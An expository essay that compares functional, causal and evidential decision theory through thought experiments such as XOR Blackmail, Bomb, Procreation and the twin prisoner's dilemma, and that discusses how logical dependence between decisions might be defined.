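FDT's formula doesn't show that the first graph is right and the third absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that could determine what would be the case if any given logical sentence were true, such as how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They could not define one, so they made the graph an input to the theory, which means that someone must in effect answer the agent's counterpossible questions before she starts to deliberate.

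Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper, which can leave out almost everything. If her graph has no arrow from her function to the laws of physics, she can suppose a different output without imagining a world that has no atoms. An answer to MacAskill would also have to explain why she may leave out that arrow but keep the one to the prediction.

The answer to Schwarz's question about other outputs likewise depends on which arrows the graph contains. In FDT's formula, each set of inputs has its own node, so setting one node leaves the others unchanged unless an arrow connects them. But one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples requires such a connection. An agent values getting fit at $1,000,000, which takes a few dozen visits to the gym, and values skipping a visit at $1,000. They argue that an FDT agent will go today, because if today's decision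 and next week's have no relevant differences, she should expect to make the same choice in both. Yet the two decisions have slightly different inputs, if only because the date has changed. FDT's advice therefore depends on which differences are relevant, and the theory has no general test for this.

### A logical do-operator

*Operationalizing FDT*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, addresses two separate questions: what exactly an agent should do to a logical graph when she supposes a different output, and where the graph's arrows come from. The post shows that the "do" in FDT's formula needs a more careful definition when some of the arrows are logical.

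In a problem due to the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. Being rescued is worth 1,000 units to her, and paying costs 1. She has now reached the town and must decide whether to pay. If her algorithm's output is "pay", the driver rescues her and she ends up with 999. If it is "don't pay", he leaves her in the desert and she gets 0.

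But she can see that she is already in town. In an ordinary causal graph, whatever lies downstream of an act is in the future, so she could not yet have observed it. In the logical graph, her rescue is downstream of her algorithm's output even though it has already happened. If she keeps that observation fixed, refusing to pay gives her 1,000 and paying gives her 999, so she refuses. To get the result that FDT is supposed to give, she must stop treating the rescue as given before she supposes an output, but still treat it as depending on that output.

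The definition must also specify whether the agent cuts the arrows that lead into her node, as an ordinary intervention does.

| | Keep observations downstream of the node | Forget observations downstream of the node |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the node | She refuses to pay | She pays |
| Leave the arrows into the node | She refuses to pay, as under EDT | She pays |

The author's best guess is an operator that forgets, cuts and then treats the chosen output as given, although the author is unsure about cutting. Cutting matters in a strange case where someone discovers a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money is not upstream of dying in her logical graph. She keeps her $10 if she cuts the arrows, but burns it if she leaves them, because the proof makes burning it a sign that she will live. The author is not convinced that anyone could be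 in this situation.

### Where the arrows come from

A causal graph implies that certain variables are independent once others are known. In the same post, the author suggests that these relations could also define logical causation, and so determine how to draw the arrows. *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly says that an agent can infer some logical dependencies from her conditional probabilities.

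The calculators show the promise of this idea and a difficulty with it. For an observer who has not done the multiplication, the two displays are correlated, and the product screens them off from each other. This fits a graph with an arrow from the product to each display, but it fits equally well with a chain from the Mongolian display to the product to the Neptunian display. The chain wrongly implies that tampering with the Mongolian display would change the product of 678 and 987.

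*Operationalizing FDT* concedes that several graphs can fit the same probabilities, but expects real graphs to contain enough other variables to rule out the wrong ones. In the calculator example, one more variable is enough to determine the arrow's direction. Suppose a stray particle sometimes hits the Mongolian calculator and makes it show 669168, whatever the product is. When the observer hears of a hit, she expects to see 669168 in Mongolia, but she still gives each candidate for the product a probability of 0.5. If an arrow ran from the display to the product, the news should have changed her opinion of the product too. The arrow must therefore run from the product to the display.

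No such test can establish a direction between 678 × 987 and 678 × 988. Each product determines the other, so any evidence about one is equally evidence about the other, and no particle can disturb either of them. Conditional independence can therefore help justify arrows from mathematical facts to physical ones, such as from a decision function to a prediction, but it helps less with arrows between mathematical facts, which are the kind at issue in Schwarz's question about FDT's outputs in different problems.

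The method also works only if the observer doesn't know the product, because once she does, her probabilities no longer show any correlation from which to infer an arrow. The author suggests that an agent could return to an earlier state of belief, perhaps by using a logical inductor's prices from an earlier day. Another suggestion, which would work even for known facts, is to treat two facts as dependent if the arguments for both are shorter to write together than separately, much as Janzing and Schölkopf compared the descriptions of two objects. A commenter objected that this would detect only positive dependence, since having a proof of one fact never makes it harder to prove another.

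In the complete procedure, an agent guesses intuitively at the logical structure, checks whether her probabilities have the independence relations that the guess implies, and revises the guess until they do. Yudkowsky and Soares had no such method for correcting a logical graph. The method still needs an initial guess, though, and the author acknowledges that a proper formal theory would not.

### Are CDT's suppositions any more possible?

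Yudkowsky and Soares respond to complaints about impossible suppositions by making the same complaint about CDT. Suppose a CDT agent plays Newcomb's problem against a perfect predictor, takes both boxes and finds only $1,000. He says that if he had taken one box, he would have got nothing. He is imagining that a predictor who never makes mistakes made one.

A case that *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed shows how such a supposition can harm an agent. In this version of the Damascus story, Death has perfectly predicted whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and she will survive only if she and Death are in different cities. She values her life at $1,000, and travel is free. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin and flip it to decide where to go. Even Death can predict the coin only half the time.

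A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed while she varies her own. Whatever probability she gives to his being in Damascus, she has at least a 50% chance of survival in one of the two cities, worth at least $500. The coin also gives her a 50% chance, but it costs $1, so she values it at $499 and refuses it. Yet she knows she will die without the coin. *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin.

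*Operationalizing FDT* contains a simpler case. Someone runs three identical simulations of a deterministic agent and offers each one a button. If at least two press it, the agent gets $1,000. If exactly one presses it, she loses $1. The copies must all make the same choice, so this loss can never occur. But a CDT agent who expects the other copies not to press imagines pressing alone and losing $1, so she doesn't press. The author concedes that FDT also relies on impossible suppositions, but finds them more reasonable than this one.

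Yudkowsky and Soares point out more generally that an agent whose behaviour is fully determined can really perform only one act, yet CDT tells her to imagine performing others. They argue that any principled objection to an FDT agent's "control" over her function's output would also count against a CDT agent's control over her act.

The two kinds of impossibility differ somewhat, however. If the past and the laws of nature determine that a CDT agent will take both boxes, she can still imagine that the laws failed for a moment in her brain and she took only one. That world would be strange but logically consistent. The same is true of a world where a predictor who has always been right makes her first mistake, unless the problem stipulates that she cannot make one. But an FDT agent who keeps her function and its input fixed cannot imagine a consistent world where the output is different.

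The countercharge therefore answers anyone who rejects FDT merely because it supposes something that could not have happened, but not the complaint that FDT has no general rule for what else changes when the output changes. A CDT agent can also test the arrows in her graph by experiment, whereas nobody can make a function give a different output for the same input. An agent who used only the correlation between her choice and her twin's would not need either kind of impossible supposition, as long as she had not yet decided what to do.

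## Is the correlation enough to decide, without the link?

Under EDT, an agent chooses by correlations alone, and in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma EDT recommends the same acts as FDT. To see whether the logical link matters to the choice, we need cases where an act correlates with something it has no logical link to, and cases where the link remains but the correlation is gone.

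### A letter that selects its readers

XOR Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, provides a correlation without a link. An agent hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter only if the house has termites or she would pay, but not both, a condition logicians call "XOR". The letter explains this rule. If it arrives, should she pay?

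Suppose 1% of houses have termites, regardless of what their owners would do with such a letter. The table shows what happens to 1,000 owners of each kind.

| | Owners who would pay | Owners who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 10 | 10 |
| Owners who receive the letter | 990 | 10 |
| Houses with termites among owners who receive it | 0 | 10 |
| Average loss per owner | $10,990 | $10,000 |

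Willingness to pay is unrelated to termites among all 2,000 owners, but among those who receive the letter, no payer has termites and every refuser does. The correlation is therefore a selection effect, like the correlation between Drescher's full box and the digit of π.

An EDT agent who has received the letter compares a loss of $1,000 if she pays with a loss of $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. An FDT agent chooses what her decision function outputs when she receives the letter. This choice affects her act and the probability that the letter comes, but not the probability of termites. Her expected loss is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so she refuses.

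A CDT agent also refuses, because whether she has termites was settled before she acted. But she and the FDT agent disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has termites, receives the letter and refuses. The FDT agent thinks that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter. The CDT agent thinks the letter would still have come and she would have lost another $1,000. Her view implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake.

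Evidentialists usually reply to the smoking lesion that an agent who knows her own desires learns nothing more about the lesion from her act. That reply fails here because the predictor's rule concerns the act itself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly and already knows she will pay. Any competent predictor can therefore take money from her by sending well-designed good news.

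A committed evidentialist can accept all this and still defend paying. Among people who read the letter, everyone who pays has a sound house and no one who refuses does. If the wealth of people who take one box is a reason to take one box, then the sound houses of people who pay are a reason to pay, and the evidence is better here because this predictor is never wrong. She can admit that, before any letter came, she would have spent up to $990 to bind herself to refuse, just as some causal decision theorists want to commit to one box in advance but still take both boxes later. Schwarz thinks that Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, probably believes EDT never goes wrong.

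The weakness of this defence is that it compares the payers only with the ten refusers who hold letters. Those ten had termites anyway, and the other 990 refusers received no letter and lost nothing. Paying does not rid a house of termites, and an evidentialist need not claim that it does. But if she appeals to results, she has to explain why only the people with letters should count.

In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, the agent's own habits sustain the correlation. She can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check. If she believes that she nearly always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, and she can expect to lose $900. An EDT agent with this belief takes the $1, which keeps the belief true. If she had started out expecting to take the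 $100, taking the $1 would have been the bad sign, and she would have taken the $100. An evidentialist can blame her initial belief that she would take the $1, but CDT and FDT agents take the $100 whatever they expected to do.

### The bomb in the open box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case, Bomb, in which the link is present but the agent's choice gives her no evidence about the prediction, because she already knows it. She must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs her $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. Such predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note explaining that she predicted Right, so taking Left would prove the prediction wrong. The agent is the last person in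 the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

Before the agent looks, choosing Left would be excellent evidence that Left is safe. Once she has seen the bomb, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so EDT and CDT both recommend Right. Her choice is still logically linked to the prediction, because the predictor's simulation computed the same function as she does. If that function outputs "Left", the predictor almost certainly placed no bomb. FDT therefore recommends Left, even though she can see the bomb.

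The calculation compares two policies for agents who see the bomb. A policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. A policy of taking Left leads to death once in 10²⁴ cases. Left therefore has the smaller expected loss if the agent values avoiding that death at less than $10²⁶.

MacAskill objects that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it. Demski replies that an agent should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem, before she sees the note. He compares someone who objects to Left after seeing the bomb to a gambler who took excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. The commenter from the institute that developed FDT compares the objection to calling people foolish for boarding a plane that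 later crashed.

The plane case differs in an important way, because the passengers had to decide before they knew about the crash, whereas MacAskill's agent knows about the bomb and can still avoid it. A defender of FDT must say that this freedom costs the agent money, since a predictor who foresees that she will avoid a visible bomb will plant one.

The same commenter shows that Guaranteed Payoffs can be expensive. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin that pays $2 for a correct call and costs $1 for a wrong one. He will pay up only if he predicts that the agent would pay after losing. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents on average. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would back out after losing, so she never wins anything. The principle likewise forbids paying the driver who rescued someone from the desert. But these examples show only that it is useful to be known as someone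 who pays, which MacAskill accepts, and not that paying is the right act after the coin has landed.

MacAskill also objects to judging choices by earlier probabilities. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both kinds and found that she prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities, he says, she should still choose avocado. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what she learns, and that the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" was better even by the earlier probabilities. This answers the sandwich case, because nobody predicted her choice in order to decide what she would taste, but it doesn't help with Bomb, where the policy affects what the agent is likely to see.

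Another reply is that the force of the example depends on what the predictor's simulation saw. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, it had every reason to choose Left, so a bomb in the real box means that the predictor made a mistake. A policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb would then cost almost nothing, and FDT would recommend it too. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. If she is, taking Left would save the real agent $100 and harm nobody. But a commenter pointed out that an agent who cares only about herself could reason that her choice matters to her only if she is real, and take Right. The example therefore counts most heavily against FDT if the simulation also saw a bomb and the agent doesn't care about copies of herself.

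Schwarz makes the same complaint as MacAskill, but about a more ordinary case. A blackmailer threatens to ruin someone who can escape by paying $1. FDT can recommend refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this person is already being blackmailed, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." A reader objected that FDT would pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer sometimes made mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares's figures support the reader. In their version, exposure costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wrongly targets 0.09% of people who would refuse. Refusing has an expected loss of $900, so FDT refuses to pay $1,000 but would pay $1. FDT would refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer's error rate were below one in a million, which, as Schwarz answered, is still possible.

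### Choosing a policy and choosing by a link

These cases combine two disputes, one about logical links and one about when to evaluate a choice. The table separates the two disputes. In its last column, the twins already exist, and neither can observe or influence the other.

| Method of choosing | XOR Blackmail | Bomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, after seeing all the evidence | Pay | Right | Cooperate |
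| EDT, choosing a policy before the letter or note | Refuse | Left | Cooperate |
| CDT, after seeing all the evidence | Refuse | Right | Defect |
| CDT, choosing a policy before the predictor acts | Refuse | Left | Defect |
| FDT | Refuse | Left | Cooperate |

An agent can take Left in Bomb without any theory of subjunctive dependence. Demski says his defence of Left needs no exotic counterfactuals, since Left is part of the best strategy for an ordinary one-player game that begins before the prediction. Someone can also agree that the simulation and the agent match because they compute the same function, and still take Right because she can see the bomb. Bomb is therefore an objection to FDT's advice, not to this explanation of the match.

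An evidentialist who chooses policies in advance agrees with FDT in all three columns. Wei Dai proposed a theory of roughly this kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares list his 2009 work among the forerunners of FDT. In his theory, a strategy gives an output for every possible input. To evaluate a strategy, the agent temporarily adds an axiom that her own program is logically equivalent to it, then recalculates her logical uncertainties and works out the expected value.

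In the prisoner's dilemma, a player using Dai's method adds the axiom that her program cooperates. Her twin runs the same program, so it follows that the twin cooperates. The method conditions on the program's output, so it doesn't need the arrows from a logical node that TDT requires to intervene on that output. This is an advantage because those arrows are hard to justify.

But conditioning on a logical fact brings in every correlation that fact has, so the agent with a proof that she will either burn $10 or die soon burns the money unless she cuts the arrows into her decision. One reply to Dai was that intervention matters here because it sets aside the causes of a decision. Another was that conditioning and intervention might coincide, since TDT already holds fixed everything that goes into the decision.

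Conditioning also fails for a strategy that the agent knows her program doesn't follow, as it does for any known falsehood. Demski reports that researchers have so far obtained only this kind of evidential conditional from logical induction, and that it agrees with FDT in some problems but not all.

### A link to one's father

In Schwarz's Procreation case, a son is deciding whether to have children, and his father may have followed FDT in the same choice. The link is between the son's decision and his father's, with no predictor involved. Because the son already exists, remaining childless would not be evidence that he was never born. Under both EDT and CDT, he should remain childless and avoid the misery that having children would cause him.

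FDT's recommendation depends on the payoffs and on the probability, q, that the son assigns to his father's choice having come from the same function as his own. Suppose a good life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 80, and never existing 0. If the function's output is "remain childless", he exists only if his father chose differently, so the expected value is (1 − q) × 100. If the output is "have a child", he exists and is miserable, which is worth 80. FDT therefore recommends having a child whenever q exceeds 0.2.

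Readers of Schwarz's post defended FDT in several ways. One argued that the case is impossible if every father faced the same choice, because the reasoning would have to go back through infinitely many generations. Another said that the father's choice must have been different, since having the son did not affect whether the father himself existed. Schwarz answered that the son only has evidence that his father faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can analyse such a case without paradox. The second reader's point still helps FDT if the son accepts it, because a difference between the two choices would lower q. A third reader objected that comparing how well CDT and FDT agents do is unfair, because a CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none.

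That last objection assumes that not existing is one of the son's options, which Schwarz denies. In Bomb, a defender of FDT can say that agents who would take Left nearly always save $100. Schwarz sees no similar sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. More of them come to exist, but that doesn't make any of their lives better, and each is miserable because of a choice he could have made differently.

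### Predictions that depend on choices

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny let past events depend on present choices without using a logical node. Standard game theory assumes that players choose independently, so each holds the others' choices fixed while varying her own. *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice* (Fourny, 2018) describes Dupuy's alternative, in which each player assumes that the others correctly predict her choice and would have predicted a different choice correctly too.

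In Fourny's example, Mary visits Peter, a baker. Peter can give her a loaf, and she can then pay or leave without paying. She would rather have the loaf for free. In the standard analysis, Peter foresees that she won't pay, so he doesn't give her the loaf. In Dupuy's analysis, Mary reasons that if she were not going to pay, Peter would have foreseen it and kept the loaf. But she has the loaf, so not paying is inconsistent with what has already happened, and she pays. The FDT agent who pays the driver after reaching town reasons the same way.

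In games where the players choose at the same time, the prediction is made elsewhere rather than earlier. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, solves such games by repeatedly removing outcomes that give a player less than she can guarantee herself. In his prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Either player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, so the outcomes that give someone 0 are removed. Among the remaining outcomes, cooperating guarantees 2, so joint defection is also removed, leaving only joint cooperation. Some games have no solution of this kind.

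Fourny argues that dependence does not require causation by comparing the prisoners to events so far apart that no signal could connect them. He adds that correlation is symmetric, so if the past correlates with the present, the present correlates with the past. He also suggests modelling experiments on entangled particles as a game between physicists and the universe, which would drop the assumption that physicists choose their measurements independently. But the physical comparison gives little support to the advice. An experimenter with one of two entangled photons can choose the angle of her filter but not the result, so entanglement gives her no way to decide what happens in the other laboratory.

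The argument from symmetry is also too quick. The correlation between rain and wet pavements is symmetric, but wetting a pavement with a hose doesn't bring rain. Fourny treats "counterfactual correlation" and "statistical correlation" as the same thing, which ignores the difference between a predictor and a lesion. His theory avoids the worst results because it stipulates dependence only between actions and predictions of them, so it would not make the presence of termites depend on payment. But this stipulation serves the same purpose as subjunctive dependence in FDT, without explaining why predictions should be special.

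When Fourny explains the agreement, he comes close to describing a shared function. He says the prisoners' interdependence requires only that they apply the same logical laws to the same assumptions, not telepathy. He also says players need only believe that others predict them perfectly, whether or not the belief is true. A false belief of this kind might make Mary honest, but it could not explain why her choice matched Peter's expectation. Fourny presents the theory as a complement to standard game theory and compares choosing between them to choosing between Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry.

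### Letting causation follow the evidence

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) proposes to end the dispute between EDT and CDT by changing what counts as causal dependence. He begins with Lewis's account of chance, on which a person who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should normally give heads a probability of 0.5. Lewis allowed an exception for someone who has a crystal ball that shows how the coin will land. That person should believe what the ball shows.

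Price imagines a free bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, and a correct bet on tails pays $50. A reliable informant tells the agent that the coin lands tails about 99% of the time when the agent bets on it.

| Bet | Average payout using the coin's chances | Average payout using the informant's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $50 | $1 |
| Tails | $25 | $49.50 |

Lewis's view of crystal balls favours tails. But suppose the agent may also decline to bet. The informant's evidence then concerns only what happens if she bets. Lewis's version of CDT requires her to ignore any evidence her own act provides about the coin, and therefore favours heads. If Lewis recommended tails when she must bet and heads when she may decline, adding an option that nobody would take would change which bet was better. Price acknowledges that Lewis excluded such cases from his decision theory, but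 thinks the exclusion gives up the argument in the cases that matter most.

Price extends a proposal by the philosopher Ned Hall, who held that if a crystal ball is reliable, the coin's chances are not what they seemed. Price suggests that causal dependence should likewise follow the probabilities an agent needs when she deliberates, which are the probabilities of each outcome given each of her acts. In the standard Newcomb problem, the contents of box B would then depend causally on her choice, and even CDT would recommend taking one box. Someone can keep the ordinary notion of causation, but must then accept that rational choice sometimes departs from it. Price recommends taking one box either way. In more realistic cases, such as medical ones, he sides with the causal theorists and argues that evidentialists should too.

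If Price is right, the twins' choices need not count as acausal, because each would depend causally on the other in the sense that matters for deciding. But this doesn't explain why their choices match. A shared computation, a common upbringing and a crystal ball could all give an agent the same probabilities, and so the same causal dependence. XOR Blackmail also raises a difficulty for the proposal. For an agent who holds the letter, the probability of termites is 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses. If causal dependence simply followed these probabilities, her payment would prevent an infestation that either began long ago or never began. To avoid this conclusion, Price would need a reason to exclude correlations that come from selection.

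### Why a causal theorist can accept the link and defect

For a causal decision theorist, neither the correlation nor its explanation is a reason to act. In a passage that Price quotes, Lewis says he would take the thousand however reliable the predictor was, because taking it would not affect whether he got his million. The theorist can agree that her choice and her twin's come from the same function, but when she decides, she considers only what her act would cause. She therefore defects, refuses to pay for the termite letter, takes Right in Bomb and remains childless in Procreation.

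This position is consistent, and it gives the more natural advice about the bomb and the father, but people who follow it do worse when others can predict them. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this shows that FDT's advice is right. He would rather build a CDT agent with different desires. If each twin cares as much about the other's money as about her own, she should compare their combined winnings. Cooperating then yields $2,000,000 instead of $1,001,000 if her twin cooperates, and $1,001,000 instead of $2,000 if her twin defects, so she cooperates even without a logical link between their choices. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

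MacAskill reaches a similar position by applying CDT to people as well as to acts. He says that defecting can be the right act even if it is best to be the kind of person who cooperates, because others often respond to what they know of someone's character. But that advantage depends on ordinary causes, so it gives someone who plays once against an isolated stranger no reason to cooperate, even if the two share a function.

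Changing an agent's desires also changes what counts as a good result for her, so it doesn't answer the original question about two selfish twins. Causal theorists could still disagree with evidentialists and defenders of FDT about that question even if they all agreed on why the twins choose alike.
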